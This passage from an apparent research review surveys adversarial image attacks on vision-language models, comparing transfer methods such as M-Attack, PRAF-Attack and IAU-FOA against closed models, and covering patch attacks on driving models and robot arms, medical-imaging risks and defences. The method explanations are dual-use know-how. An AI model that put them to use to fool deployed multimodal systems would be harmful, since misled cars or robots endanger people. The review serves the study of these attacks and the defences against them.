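An attacker doesn't know which encoder a closed model uses, but that encoder was probably trained on captioned images from the internet, as open encoders were. According to the non-robust-features account, an adversarial change transfers if it contains patterns that the closed model's encoder has also learned.

The difficulty is that the search doesn't look for shared patterns. It follows whatever moves the open encoder fastest, and much of that is peculiar to the one encoder. A simple model shows why using several helps. Suppose the gradient of encoder j is

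gⱼ = c + sⱼ

where c is a part that all encoders have in common and sⱼ is specific to encoder j. Averaging over J encoders leaves c unchanged, while the specific parts partly cancel. If they are unrelated and equally long, their average is shorter by a factor of √J. Let c have length 1 and each sⱼ length 3, at right angles to c. The cosine similarity between the search direction and c is then 0.32 with one encoder, 0.50 with three and 0.60 with five.

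Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, measured the effect by replacing three CLIP encoders with one. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate fell from 49.2% to 1% for M-Attack, a 2025 method, and from 76.8% to 23% for their own method. Against GPT-5.4, none of the four methods they tried got above 7% with a single encoder. These drops are much steeper than the toy calculation suggests. One possible reason is that a description changes only once the evidence for the target outweighs that for the source, so a moderately better direction can turn many near misses into successes.

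Random changes to the picture during the search serve the same purpose. A closed model resizes an image and cuts it into patches in its own way, so a pattern that works only when aligned with one encoder's grid will fail there. Cropping, rescaling or recolouring the picture differently at each step mostly preserves changes that work under many conditions. When Jia and colleagues left out their random shifts in brightness and colour balance, average success on the 100 pairs fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

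### From one vector to many parts

In 2023, Yunqing Zhao and others showed that matching a picture to a target in an open encoder such as CLIP could change what open vision-language models wrote about the picture. They matched a single vector for the whole image. Yuan and colleagues later tested this method with 100 pairs on six closed models from 2025 and 2026, and it succeeded on at most one pair per model.

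M-Attack (Zhaoyi Li and others, 2025) matches randomly cropped regions of the altered picture to the target, using several CLIP encoders at once. The paper's title claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Two later studies that counted a similarity above 0.5 as success got 57.6% and 68.1% on GPT-4o. The gap may come from differences in the scoring rule or image pairs, or from changes to the model offered under the same name.

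FOA-Attack, also from 2025 and the forerunner of IAU-FOA, keeps the match between whole-image vectors and adds a match between parts. It groups the patch vectors of each picture into clusters and pairs the clusters by optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one set of weights onto another. Suppose the altered picture has a dog cluster and a steps cluster, the target has a cat cluster and a sofa cluster, and each cluster carries half of its picture's weight. The dissimilarities might be as follows:

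| | Cat | Sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Steps | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Pairing dog with cat and steps with sofa gives 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35, while the opposite pairing gives 0.85. The loss is the smaller figure, and the search changes the pixels to lower it. Unlike TokRA, which matches visual tokens position by position, this loss doesn't require the cat to be where the dog was. That flexibility seems sensible for a hidden model whose grid is unknown, and it fits the finding that shuffling LLaVA's image tokens hardly affected its ability to name objects.

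Ordinary optimal transport must assign all the weight, so a cluster with no good counterpart is still matched to a poor one. IAU-FOA relaxes this requirement for clusters that match poorly. This raised success by about four points on the 100 pairs, whereas removing the clusters lowered it by 16 points.

Among the other methods from 2026, M-Attack-v2 averages over many crops to make the gradient steadier. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MPCAttack, which combines CLIP with two encoders trained in other ways: DINOv2, trained without captions, and the encoder of a small vision-language model. It also pushes the picture away from the source's features. FRA-Attack, by Yuan and colleagues, matches the features that vary most sharply from patch to patch and smooths the gradient before each change to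 the pixels. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAF-Attack, which starts from a coarse version of the target and adds detail in stages. It also matches features from the encoders' middle layers, choosing the layers whose gradients best agree with those of the whole-image match.

GPT-5.4 is the only closed model on which somebody has tried all of these methods with the 0.5 criterion:

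| Method | Main addition | Success on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and others, 2023 | Match of one whole-image vector | 0% |
| M-Attack, 2025 | Random crops, several encoders | 22–23% |
| FOA-Attack, 2025 | Match between clusters of patches | 27–30% |
| M-Attack-v2, 2026 | Averaging over many crops | 37–38% |
| MPCAttack, 2026 | Encoders from three kinds of training | 38–39% |
| FRA-Attack, 2026 | Filtering by spatial frequency | 44.5% |
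| PRAF-Attack, 2026 | Middle layers, coarse-to-fine target | 60.8% |
| IAU-FOA, 2026 | Flexible cluster match, varied brightness and colour | 67.2% |

Where the table gives a range, two or three studies tested the method separately, and their results agree closely. Most attacks on vision-language models are not replicated this well. The studies aren't fully independent, because Xiaojun Jia worked on two of the three, and all three took their images from the same two collections and used the same style of judge.

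The newest method's lead over the oldest ones may come partly from using more encoders. Jia and colleagues state that they gave nearly every rival method the same five encoders as their own. But they report 44.0% for M-Attack on the open model InternVL3-78B, which is close to the 43.1% that Wang and colleagues got with the attack's original three encoders and far below the 66.1% they got with all five. FOA-Attack shows the same pattern. The comparison with MPCAttack is more reliable because its standard version uses the same five encoders.

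When Wang and colleagues removed the middle layers from PRAF-Attack, its success rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36% in a test on 100 pairs. TokRA also did better on Qwen3-VL when it matched only features from the encoder's middle layers. Because these were different attacks on different models, the results suggest that an encoder's final output is generally a poor guide for the search.

### How far the success rate depends on the threshold

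In the version of the judge's instructions that Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues print, a score of 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, and 0.8 to 0.9 means the same subject with highly related descriptions. Under these instructions, the judge should also ignore fine detail and not penalise extra information that doesn't contradict the other text. So a success at 0.5 means roughly that the model named the target's main subject.

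Wang and colleagues report results at five thresholds. The averages in the last row cover six closed models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 and 3.1, and Claude 4.6 and 4.7.

| Attack and model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack on GPT-4o | 68.1% | 47.8% | 38.3% | 22.4% | 6.4% |
| PRAF-Attack on GPT-4o | 92.5% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 54.3% | 20.6% |
| PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 40.8% | 31.8% | 17.7% | 3.0% |
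| PRAF-Attack, average | 75.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% | 30.5% | 9.6% |

PRAF-Attack succeeds three times in four at the usual threshold and less than one time in ten at the strictest. At a threshold of 0.9, no method reached a 10% success rate on any closed model other than GPT-4o. If IAU-FOA's scores were spread in the same way as PRAF-Attack's, its 66.7% success rate would fall to about 27% at 0.8 and 8% at 0.9, but this is only an extrapolation from a similar method.

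A similarity threshold of 0.7 or 0.8 seems a reasonable test of whether the model described the target scene, as opposed to mentioning its subject. Even at 0.5, descriptions of unrelated pictures almost never pass. Chain of Attack, an earlier method that scarcely works under these conditions, scored 0.0% on all six closed models at that threshold. However, two accurate descriptions of one picture can differ. When Li and colleagues ran the same weak method in an untargeted form, nearly all of GPT-5's descriptions stayed close to those of the original images, and the average similarity between the two sets was 0.81. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore reject many good descriptions, so the fall to 9.6% exaggerates how badly the attack does.

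Success rates also depend on who writes the reference description. In most tests, the attacked model describes the target image itself. Li and colleagues also compared answers with the human-written captions in Flickr30K, a set of photographs. MPCAttack's average success rate on four closed models fell from 63.4% to 19.1%, and its rate on GPT-5 fell from 88.0% to 24.8%. They suggest that a model's one sentence can't cover everything in a photograph's five captions. This can explain only part of the fall, because GPT-5's descriptions of barely affected Flickr30K pictures scored about 0.65 against the human captions, and roughly 85% of them still passed the 0.5 threshold. The rest must come from the attack doing worse on these photographs or from borderline matches that fall below the threshold when the reference is stricter.

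None of these thresholds tests whether the source object is gone. The score compares the answer only with the target's description, so a sentence that puts the target's subject in the source's setting may pass. Zhang and colleagues counted a complete replacement only if the model also denied the original object, and their rates would probably have been much higher under the rule used here. Li and colleagues came closer to asking directly, using yes/no questions from MME. They asked about the altered picture using a question whose correct answer for the target picture was yes. MPCAttack's success rate was 63.4% on GPT-4o, 36.0% on GPT-5 and 10.0% on Claude 3.5. Li and colleagues give no rate for unaltered pictures, and a model that tends to answer yes would pass some of these questions without any attack.

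### Newer models and "thinking" modes

Running one method on successive models shows whether they are getting harder to fool. MPCAttack has the longest record, with the first column below from Li and colleagues and the others from Jia and colleagues:

| Company | Older model | Model from the main 2026 test | Model from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 88.0% | GPT-5.4: 39.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 31.5% |
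| Anthropic | Claude 3.5: 8.2% | Claude Opus 4.8: 72.4% | Claude Opus 5: 68.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0: 78.9% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 67.3% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 71.3% |

OpenAI's models became much harder to fool with this method, Anthropic's became much easier to fool, and Google's hardly changed. The two studies are not perfectly comparable. For example, Li and colleagues got 78.4% on GPT-4o, while Wang and colleagues got 87.9% with the same method. But that difference of about ten points can't explain changes of 50 or 60 points.

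A new encoder, a different way of resizing images or training on attacked pictures could each have produced such a change, but the companies publish too little for outsiders to tell which did. The low figure for Claude 3.5 is not clear evidence of robustness, because an untargeted version of MPCAttack changed 66.7% of its descriptions. However, even the weakest attacks changed 36% to 42% of Claude's descriptions, compared with 5% to 13% for the other three models in that test.

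IAU-FOA reversed most of the drop in success rate on OpenAI's models, raising the rate on GPT-5.6 Sol from 31.5% to 61.4%. An old attack's low success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a newer attack will work, as the results on Phi-3.5-Vision and at small budgets also suggested.

Several commercial models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which companies often call a thinking mode. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in standard and thinking modes on 1,000 pairs. For FRA-Attack, the success rates in the two modes were 44.5% and 46.1% on GPT-5.4, 76.8% and 74.0% on Claude, and 50.8% and 51.0% on Gemini. Across all four attacks and three models, thinking raised the success rate in six of the 12 comparisons, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one. The changes ranged from −3.6 to +3.8 percentage points and averaged zero.

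Yuan and colleagues conclude that the attack corrupts what the model sees before it starts to reason, and that reasoning can't recover the missing evidence. The result fits this explanation well, but the models only had to describe a picture in a sentence, which takes little reasoning. Nothing prompted them to check whether the image was reliable. A harder test would ask whether the parts of the scene fit together, or would let the model enlarge regions of the image to get new visual tokens. Reasoning might help more in such tests.

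### Sixteen levels against four

All the rates above come from a budget of 16/255, except those for AdvDiffVLM, a method with no such limit that some of the studies ran for comparison. That budget is four times the 4/255 that Zhang and colleagues used for much of their work with the weights of Qwen3-VL. Wang and colleagues report that the altered pictures have an average PSNR of 28.2 dB for PRAF-Attack and 26.5 dB for MPCAttack, which correspond to root mean squared errors of about 10 and 12 levels out of 255. At 4/255 the error can't exceed 4 levels. In a PRAF-Attack picture with the average PSNR, at least a third of the colour values must have moved by more than 4 levels.

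Structural similarity to the original was between 0.64 and 0.74 for all the attacks, well below the 0.94 that Guesmi and Shafique reported for their object-hiding method on LLaVA. Wang and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and found visible artefacts in those from two rival methods, but they did not run a test with viewers. Several of the papers use the word "imperceptible", but no measurement here supports it.

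Results on Qwen3-VL allow a rough comparison of attacks with and without access to the model's weights. TokRA, with full access and a perturbation budget of 4/255, made the model confirm the target object in 80.6% of pairs. FRA-Attack, with no access and a budget of 16/255, succeeded on 80.6% of pairs with the 8-billion-parameter version. The exact match is a coincidence because the pairs and success criteria differ, but the results suggest that an attacker without the weights needs a change several times larger to get a broadly similar effect. Yuan and colleagues also found that their method's advantage over older ones grew with the budget, so the ranking of the methods might be less clear at a budget as small as 4/255.

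Jia and colleagues resized the source images to 224 by 224 pixels before altering them, and the attacker controlled the file sent to the model. An ordinary phone photograph has many more pixels and may be compressed before it reaches the model. The attacks lose some of their effect after such processing but keep a good part of it.

### Does the altered picture contain a trace of the target?

Li and colleagues show the pixel changes as images and write that MPCAttack's changes capture the target's characteristics better than those of other methods. If the changes contain a recognisable cat, the attack is more like a faint double exposure than an optical trick. The model's description would then exaggerate something that is in the file, and it would not be quite right to say that the cat was absent.

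The evidence for this is weak because it consists of the researchers' interpretation of a few examples whose targets they already knew. Anyone who knows to look for a cat will find it easier to see one in noise. Pixel changes are also usually amplified for print, so a shape that is clear on the page may be invisible at its real strength.

Some of the indirect evidence points towards coarse, picture-like structure. FRA-Attack weakens the fine-grained part of the gradient, which leaves changes that vary slowly across the image. This raised success from 39.0% to 44.5% on GPT-5.4 and from 72.7% to 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 53.1% to 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. PRAF-Attack has trouble when the target contains dense text and the source has strong black-and-white textures, as one would expect if the attack had to draw a rough layout of the target over the source.

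Ilyas and colleagues found that matching a classifier's features produced an image resembling the target only if the classifier had been trained to resist attacks. Searching for a change that works on five encoders, and after random crops and recolouring, may have a similar effect. In a blind test, researchers could show people the amplified changes without the photographs and ask them to pick the target out of ten pictures. If people did much better than one in ten, that would suggest the changes do resemble the target. Researchers could then show them the altered photographs at normal strength to find out whether anyone can see the trace without amplification.

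### What transfer says about the features encoders share

Other networks usually did not give the target's label to the images that Sabour and colleagues made, but modern transfer attacks do produce the chosen object in the output of models that the attacker can't inspect. For this to work, the hidden encoder has to represent the added patterns as the same thing the open encoders do. That is much stronger evidence of shared features than both models merely getting the image wrong.

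With one CLIP encoder, M-Attack reached 1% or 2% on all three closed models, so most of what the search finds in one encoder does not transfer to another. The part that does transfer becomes useful only when the search uses several encoders together, which filters out the rest.

Common ancestry would explain transfer more simply than common features. If a company built its closed model on CLIP or a relative, the attack would be working on a modified copy of a surrogate, and this can't be ruled out. Among open models, FRA-Attack used only CLIP encoders as surrogates and did well on Qwen3-VL, whose encoder started from SigLIP 2 and was then trained much further. SigLIP 2 was trained separately from CLIP, so direct ancestry doesn't explain that result, although both families learned from captioned images.

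Other results also don't fit the idea that attacks transfer better to models related to the encoders used to build them. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP 2 among their open encoders, the attack transferred less well, even though many newer models use encoders from the SigLIP family. Adding DINOv2 and the encoder of the small InternVL3 model to M-Attack improved its results by 23 points on InternVL3-78B but only 7.5 on InternVL3.5-14B, though both are related to the small InternVL3 model.

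Google's open model Gemma 3 is the clearest exception to easy transfer. FRA-Attack succeeded on 28.0% of pairs there, compared with 57% to 87% on the five other open models that Yuan and colleagues tested. Even 28.0% overstates the attack's effect, because four methods that failed almost everywhere else succeeded on 9% to 16% of pairs on Gemma 3, which suggests that its descriptions often match the target's by accident. Using a different method, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues exploited near-zero directions, which also helped attacks least on Gemma 3. The reason could lie in the model's encoder, its connector or the way it compresses visual tokens.

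To tell whether attacks transfer because of shared features or shared origins, researchers would have to train a new encoder from scratch on pictures that none of the open encoders had seen, then attack it with changes computed on the open ones. If a model built on the new encoder still reported the chosen object, the shared features would have to come from the pictures themselves.

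## Tests on robots, vehicles and medical systems, and the record of real incidents

In the transfer experiments, the attacker uploaded the altered picture as a file. A robot or car takes its own pictures, so an attacker has to break into the system and change them, or put something in front of the camera. An attacker with access to the files can change every pixel faintly, while one who can only place objects in view normally uses a patch, a printed pattern that covers a small part of the picture and usually has no limit on its colours. In both cases, the change also has to work on whatever model the robot or car runs.

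### Rerouting a robot through its stored map

Before the Janus experiments, Islam, Salman and colleagues altered the photographs in the map used by LM-Nav, a robot navigation system (*Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, 2024). The map is a graph of places that a person has already driven the robot through. Each place, or node, has a front and a rear photograph. GPT-3 turns an instruction into a list of landmarks, such as "a fire hydrant" or "a stop sign", and CLIP scores how well each node's photographs match each landmark. A search then looks for a route that passes good matches in the right order without being too long.

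Let P(v|lᵢ) be the match between node v and the i-th landmark, D(w,v) the cost of travelling between two nodes, and α a constant. The best score for standing at v with the first i landmarks visited is

Q(i,v) = max[ Q(i−1,v) + P(v|lᵢ), max over w of ( Q(i,w) − α·D(w,v) ) ]

The robot either counts the landmark where it stands or arrives from a neighbouring node w.

The attacker chooses a destination, and the program finds the shortest path to it and picks the nodes on that path whose photographs already match the landmarks best. It then alters those photographs to match the landmarks' names, using the embedding-matching procedure of Salman and colleagues. If a node elsewhere still matches a landmark better, the program weakens that match. LM-Nav should then appear to pass every landmark on the way to the attacker's destination.

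Islam and colleagues tried this on two graphs of recorded outdoor images, with 278 and 241 nodes and ten routes each:

| Measure | Larger graph | Smaller graph |
|---|---|---|
| Route ended somewhere other than intended | 100% | 100% |
| Altered nodes matched to the intended landmark | 91.7% | 79.9% |
| Overlap with the attacker's planned path | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Route ended at the attacker's destination | 90% | 30% |

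In the smaller graph, seven of the ten attacks misdirected the robot without sending it where the attacker wanted. Islam and colleagues attribute this to the way LM-Nav adds up scores. Suppose the attacker's destination matches the last landmark with a score of 0.5, but traveling there subtracts 0.3, leaving 0.2. LM-Nav will instead choose an earlier altered node that matches the same landmark with a score of 0.3, because the robot is already there and loses nothing for travel.

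The altered photographs had an average PSNR of 40 to 43 dB, or an error of about two levels out of 255, with no fixed limit on any one pixel. But an attacker who can write to the map could also replace photographs or edit the connections between nodes. Keeping the changes faint helps only if somebody inspects the pictures, and a checksum on the files would catch them as easily as a crude edit. The experiments ran on a workstation with recorded images, so they tested planned routes that no robot drove.

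The altered images may also be fragile. Islam and colleagues found that adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 moved their embeddings much more than those of ordinary photographs, which let a simple detector tell the two apart with 96.3% accuracy. If that noise is on a scale from 0 to 1, saving the images in an ordinary format, which rounds them to whole colour levels, would introduce errors about a hundred times larger and might undo some of the attack.

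### The car that left its route

Zini and colleagues cite an earlier driving study as showing "trajectory deviations in 70% of physical trials". That study, *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), put Dolphins, a vision-language model built for driving, in control of a real test vehicle and gave it the instruction "go straight". The vehicle left its route in seven of ten runs under attack and in none of ten without an attack. The 70% rate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 40% to 89%), but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

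The test used a physical car, but a program computed the noise in real time and added it directly to the model's input. Nobody placed an object by the road, so the test doesn't show at what distance an attack would work and gives no evidence about patches. An attacker who can insert noise between the camera and the model could presumably also replace the frames. ADVEDM's driving and robot-arm tests have the same limitation.

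An attack counted as successful if the vehicle left its intended route, whether or not the model reported a particular false object. Zhang, Wang and colleagues list targeted attacks as future work. Their main experiments used a perturbation budget of 0.1, or about 25 pixel levels, well above the 16 used in most transfer attacks. Only two of the seven deviations produced a warning and a braking response within half a second.

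The study gives better evidence on how the wording of instructions affects the attack. A driver might say "turn left ahead" or "turn left at the intersection", and an attacker can't know which, so the attack optimises the noise over several rewordings. On DriveLM, another driving model, it lowered the overall test score by 17.0 points with the original wording and by an average of 6.6 points when each question came in five versions. It lost most of its effect, but kept more than a standard attack, which dropped from 14.1 points to 1.7.

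### A stop sign through the camera

Printing, lighting, viewing angle and the camera can all weaken the effect of a printed patch. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measured some of this loss for a targeted hallucination, in which the attack tries to make a model report a stop sign where there is none. GPT-4o first picks a plausible surface in the road scene. The attack then changes a region covering about 1% of the image so that the whole image's features, in three CLIP encoders, move towards those of a generated picture of the target. The patch's colours stay within 16 levels of the surface they cover, so it is much less conspicuous than most.

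One driving test used altered images of 992 road scenes without stop signs. Each model had to describe the object most likely to influence the car's next decision. GPT-4o then compared the answer with the target description, using the same 0.5 threshold as the transfer studies. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of scenes with GPT-4o, 26.1% with GPT-4.1 and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. On unaltered scenes, the rate was 0.0% for every model.

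For the physical test, Guo and colleagues printed patches for ten real scenes and photographed them with a phone. They added terms to the loss that favour smooth, printable colours, and they varied rotation, position and brightness during the search. The table gives the number of successes out of ten:

| Model | Altered file | Printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 5 | 3 |
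| GPT-4o | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 2 |

Across the forty trials, successes fell from 15 with the digital files to 8 with photographs of the prints. FOA-Attack, which Guo and colleagues adapted to patches, fell from 8 to 2. The trials aren't independent, because each model was tested on the same ten scenes, and the numbers are too small to rank the models. They suggest that even an attack designed for printing loses about half its successes once it is printed and photographed. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tests didn't involve a vehicle.

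Size is another obstacle. In the digital test, the patch was 120 pixels wide in a picture 1,600 pixels wide. To take up the same share of the picture from a camera with a 70-degree horizontal view, a flat object must be about 1 metre wide when it is 10 metres away, and over 3 metres wide at 30 metres. Billboards therefore suit such an attack better than stickers. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) restricts its patches to existing advertising displays. It samples video frames every half second from about 30 metres away until the car passes, and measures the share in which the model recommends the attacker's unsafe action.

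That gives 8 to 12 frames per run, which implies a speed of roughly 20 to 30 km/h. At 100 km/h, the car would cover the same 30 metres in about a second, leaving two or three frames. The share of frames in which the attack works is a better measure than the result from a single photograph, but it doesn't show what the car would do. One wrong answer might go unnoticed, while several in a row could make the car brake. Simulators can test this because each decision changes what the camera sees next. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) uses the CARLA driving simulator to test two scenarios, one that hides pedestrians at a crossing and another that interferes with steering on a highway.

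### Robot arms

Newer robot experiments use vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output movements instead of text. Several groups have tested these models on real arms with printed patches in view. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), the open model OpenVLA-7B controlled the arm, and an 18 by 18 cm patch stood in the workspace facing an overhead camera. Over 50 trials per condition, success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that average success across three tasks on a different arm fell from 72.0% to 23.0%, with 100 trials per condition.

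These are large effects on real hardware, and the samples are far bigger than in the driving tests. But the tests measure failure, which can also happen because the arm misjudges a distance or because any unfamiliar object in view confuses it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) includes a control for the second cause. On a standard set of simulated tasks, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time without a patch, 39.5% with a patch that nobody had optimised, and 86.0% with one optimised without access to the model's weights. The presence of a patch therefore accounts for some of the failures, but far fewer than the optimised pattern does.

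The same study demonstrated a targeted attack on a real robot arm. With the printed patch in view, the arm moved to the attacker's chosen position and stayed there instead of putting a slice of bread in a basket. It resumed the task when someone removed the patch and stopped again when the patch was put back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the behaviour, although it comes from a single demonstration.

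*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports the closest robot counterpart to a targeted hallucination. A robot arm was told to pick up a toy bee, while a patch on the wall was meant to make it pick up a watch. It picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an older attack. Without a patch, it picked up the bee every time. The difference between the two attacks could easily be chance, but the patches clearly redirected the arm.

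We can't tell from the arm experiments whether the model mistook the watch for a bee. It could have represented both objects correctly while the patch steered the movement directly, much as output-text attacks steer a model's words. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by probing the visual tokens or by using a model that also describes the scene before it acts. Without such a test, the experiments are evidence that patches can control behaviour, but only weak evidence that they cause hallucinated objects.

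### A match with the deployed model

Most of these attacks need the weights of the model they attack or of a closely related one. But in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch made without access to the robot's model caused every run to fail across three tasks, each repeated three times. The patch also worked at different positions. According to the paper, transfer is harder on real robots than in simulation partly because the controller smooths the arm's path and the mechanics can absorb some wrong decisions.

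Making an unfamiliar model produce a chosen outcome is much harder than making it fail. When the task-redirection study tested patches made for one variant of a robot model on other variants, the best success rate was 12.0%. This figure is only roughly comparable with the failure rates because the studies use different models and tasks, but targeted attacks on still images also succeed less often than untargeted ones.

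An attacker in the field can't adjust the patch for each instruction the robot receives. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) therefore optimises a reusable patch over several tasks, and the attacker chooses which object the robot mishandles by where they place the patch. The patch is meant to disrupt the handling of that object, not to make the robot see a different one.

### Medical images

A medical scanner normally delivers a file, so no second camera comes between the attacker's change and the model. This makes the conditions closer to those of the laboratory attacks, provided the attacker can get into the hospital's storage or network. Zini and colleagues name medical imaging as an area of concern, but they experimented on ImageNet photographs, and their success rates don't apply to scans.

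Medical images may be easier or harder to attack than ordinary photos. Two chest X-rays look far more alike than a dog and a kitchen, so the target's embedding may be close to the source's. But if an encoder barely distinguishes a healthy lung from a diseased one, the attacker lacks a clearly distinct embedding to target. File formats also matter because scanners often record thousands of grey levels. If a program maps 4,096 levels evenly onto 256, 16 steps in the original file become one step in the model's picture, so a change of one or two steps in the scan would mostly vanish.

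A false finding is also a small local change, so experiments that add one object are a better guide than those that replace a whole scene. A convincing test would try to induce a specific finding in a specific place, such as a nodule in the left lung, and check whether the rest of the report stays the same. It would also need the model's false-positive rate on the unaltered scans, and radiologists to confirm that the altered scans still look normal. Without that confirmation, a changed answer might reflect a visible change in the scan.

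### What incident reports can show

In the driving and robot experiments, researchers attacked systems under their own control. Guo and colleagues exposed no vehicles to their patches and removed the patches after testing. Experiments like these can show that an attack works under certain conditions, but not whether anyone has used one against a deployed system.

Incident reports would be a poor guide to how often people attack models by making faint changes to every pixel. The altered picture looks normal, and the false answer resembles the hallucinations these models produce without any attack. An operator who noticed the error would probably blame the model. Proving an attack would require the exact file the model received, and many systems keep only a compressed copy or none. A lack of confirmed cases could therefore mean either that attacks are rare or that they go unnoticed.

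Printed patches are different because they leave an object behind. Investigators could photograph a strange poster beside a crash site, put it back in front of the camera and see whether the error returns, as in the bread-slice demonstration. If cars or robots with these models were common and nobody had reported such an object, that would be some evidence that patch attacks are rare. It would be weaker evidence that they don't work, since people may have easier ways to cause a crash.

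## Defence experiments and what they show about the cause

A defence usually changes only one part of the system, so it can also test what causes the hallucination. If a different encoder stops the false object from appearing, the attack depended on a weakness of the old encoder. If retraining the language model stops it, the way the language model used its visual tokens also mattered. These conclusions hold only if the attacker can optimise a new image against the changed system. An image optimised for the old system may fail simply because something has changed, and a new search might succeed.

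### Compressing, shifting and regenerating the picture

The least demanding defences process the picture before it reaches the encoder. Akbarian and colleagues tried several, including their own, on the ImageBind illusions that Zhang, Jha and colleagues released. Their method uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses a picture into a short code and redraws it from that code. The redrawn picture tends to lose fine pixel patterns. The VAE also adds random noise to the code, so every pass gives a slightly different picture. The defence draws ten versions, runs the whole task on each and takes the most common answer.

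As in the original study, the main test had a classifier label the pictures that BindDiffusion generated. The table gives the classifier's first choice:

| Treatment | Attacked image: target object | Attacked image: real object | Unaltered image: real object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 42% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 25% | 37% |
| Blur | 0% | 26% | 29% |
| Random affine change (such as a shift or rotation) | 0% | 32% | 36% |
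| Mirror flip | 0% | 17% | 45% |
| Random colour changes | 1% | 12% | 35% |
| VAE, one version | 0% | 22% | 43% |
| VAE, ten versions and a vote | 0% | 43% | 46% |

Every treatment removed the target, even a mirror flip, which loses no information. The supplement by Akbarian and colleagues helps explain why. An ordinary photograph and its flipped version had a cosine similarity of 0.90 in ImageBind, but an attacked photograph and its flipped version had only 0.26. The encoder responds similarly to a real dog facing either way, but its response to the attacker's pattern depends on exact pixel positions.

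Recovering the real object was harder. A single pass through the VAE recovered it 22% of the time, no better than JPEG compression or blur. Voting raised this to 43%, but the simpler treatments weren't tested with voting. Voting over ten randomly shifted copies might work just as well. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 100 pictures, so the small gains on unaltered images could be chance. Akbarian and colleagues report that the VAE takes less than 2% of the running time, but this leaves out the time needed to run the rest of the task ten times.

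These illusions are probably an easy case for a defence. Jia and colleagues vary the brightness and colour balance at every step of their search so that the attack will work on unfamiliar models, which should also help it survive defensive colour changes. Resizing works best against fine patterns and does little against the coarse ones that some transfer attacks use. Shrinking a picture to half its width and height replaces each 2×2 block of pixels with roughly its average, so changes of +4, −4, −4 and +4 to the four values cancel, while a change of +4 to all four remains.

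Preprocessing the image as a defence provides little evidence about which part of the model causes the hallucinations, because it changes the input to both the encoder and the language model.

### When the attacker knows about the treatment

Akbarian and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the VAE and optimises the pixels through it. They counted an attack as successful if the embedding reached a similarity of 0.8 with the target text within 3,000 steps. Attacks generally reached 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps without the VAE, but none succeeded with it, and most stayed below 0.19. The 0.8 threshold is strict, since attacks on the undefended system first succeeded at an average similarity of 0.52, but 0.19 is also far below 0.52.

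The defence may be weaker than this result suggests, because an attack can also fail when its gradients are poor. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that several published defences for image classifiers only made the gradient hard to compute, and broke them by working around the problem. A VAE is an ordinary neural network, and an attacker with its weights can compute gradients through it, so it is a little suspicious that the search made almost no progress. The search also ran for fewer than half the 7,500 steps used to make the original illusions. The defence's success against an informed attacker is provisional until someone outside the team has tried to break it.

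*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested an even simpler treatment, adding random noise to the picture, on LLaVA-1.5 with its usual CLIP encoder. The attacker knew the range of the noise and averaged the loss over many noisy copies to favour changes that would work regardless of the exact noise. The noise still raised the model's scores on attacked images from near zero to about the level of models with specially trained encoders, and barely affected its scores on clean images. However, the gains did not extend to attackers with full knowledge of the system, so the study presents noise only as a defence against attackers who don't know how the user processes the image.

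In the same study, the visual tokens of attacked and clean images had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 without noise and 0.71 with strong noise. The noise partly undid the attack before the tokens reached the language model.

### What a guarantee would require

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a given limit can alter the answer. None of the defences in this section has such a proof. The best-known certified defence is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and others developed for classifiers in 2019. This method, which resembles the noise defence, adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common answer. One could apply it to a vision-language model by asking a yes/no question, which turns the model into a classifier with two answers.

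If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives the same answer with probability at least p, the proof covers every change shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

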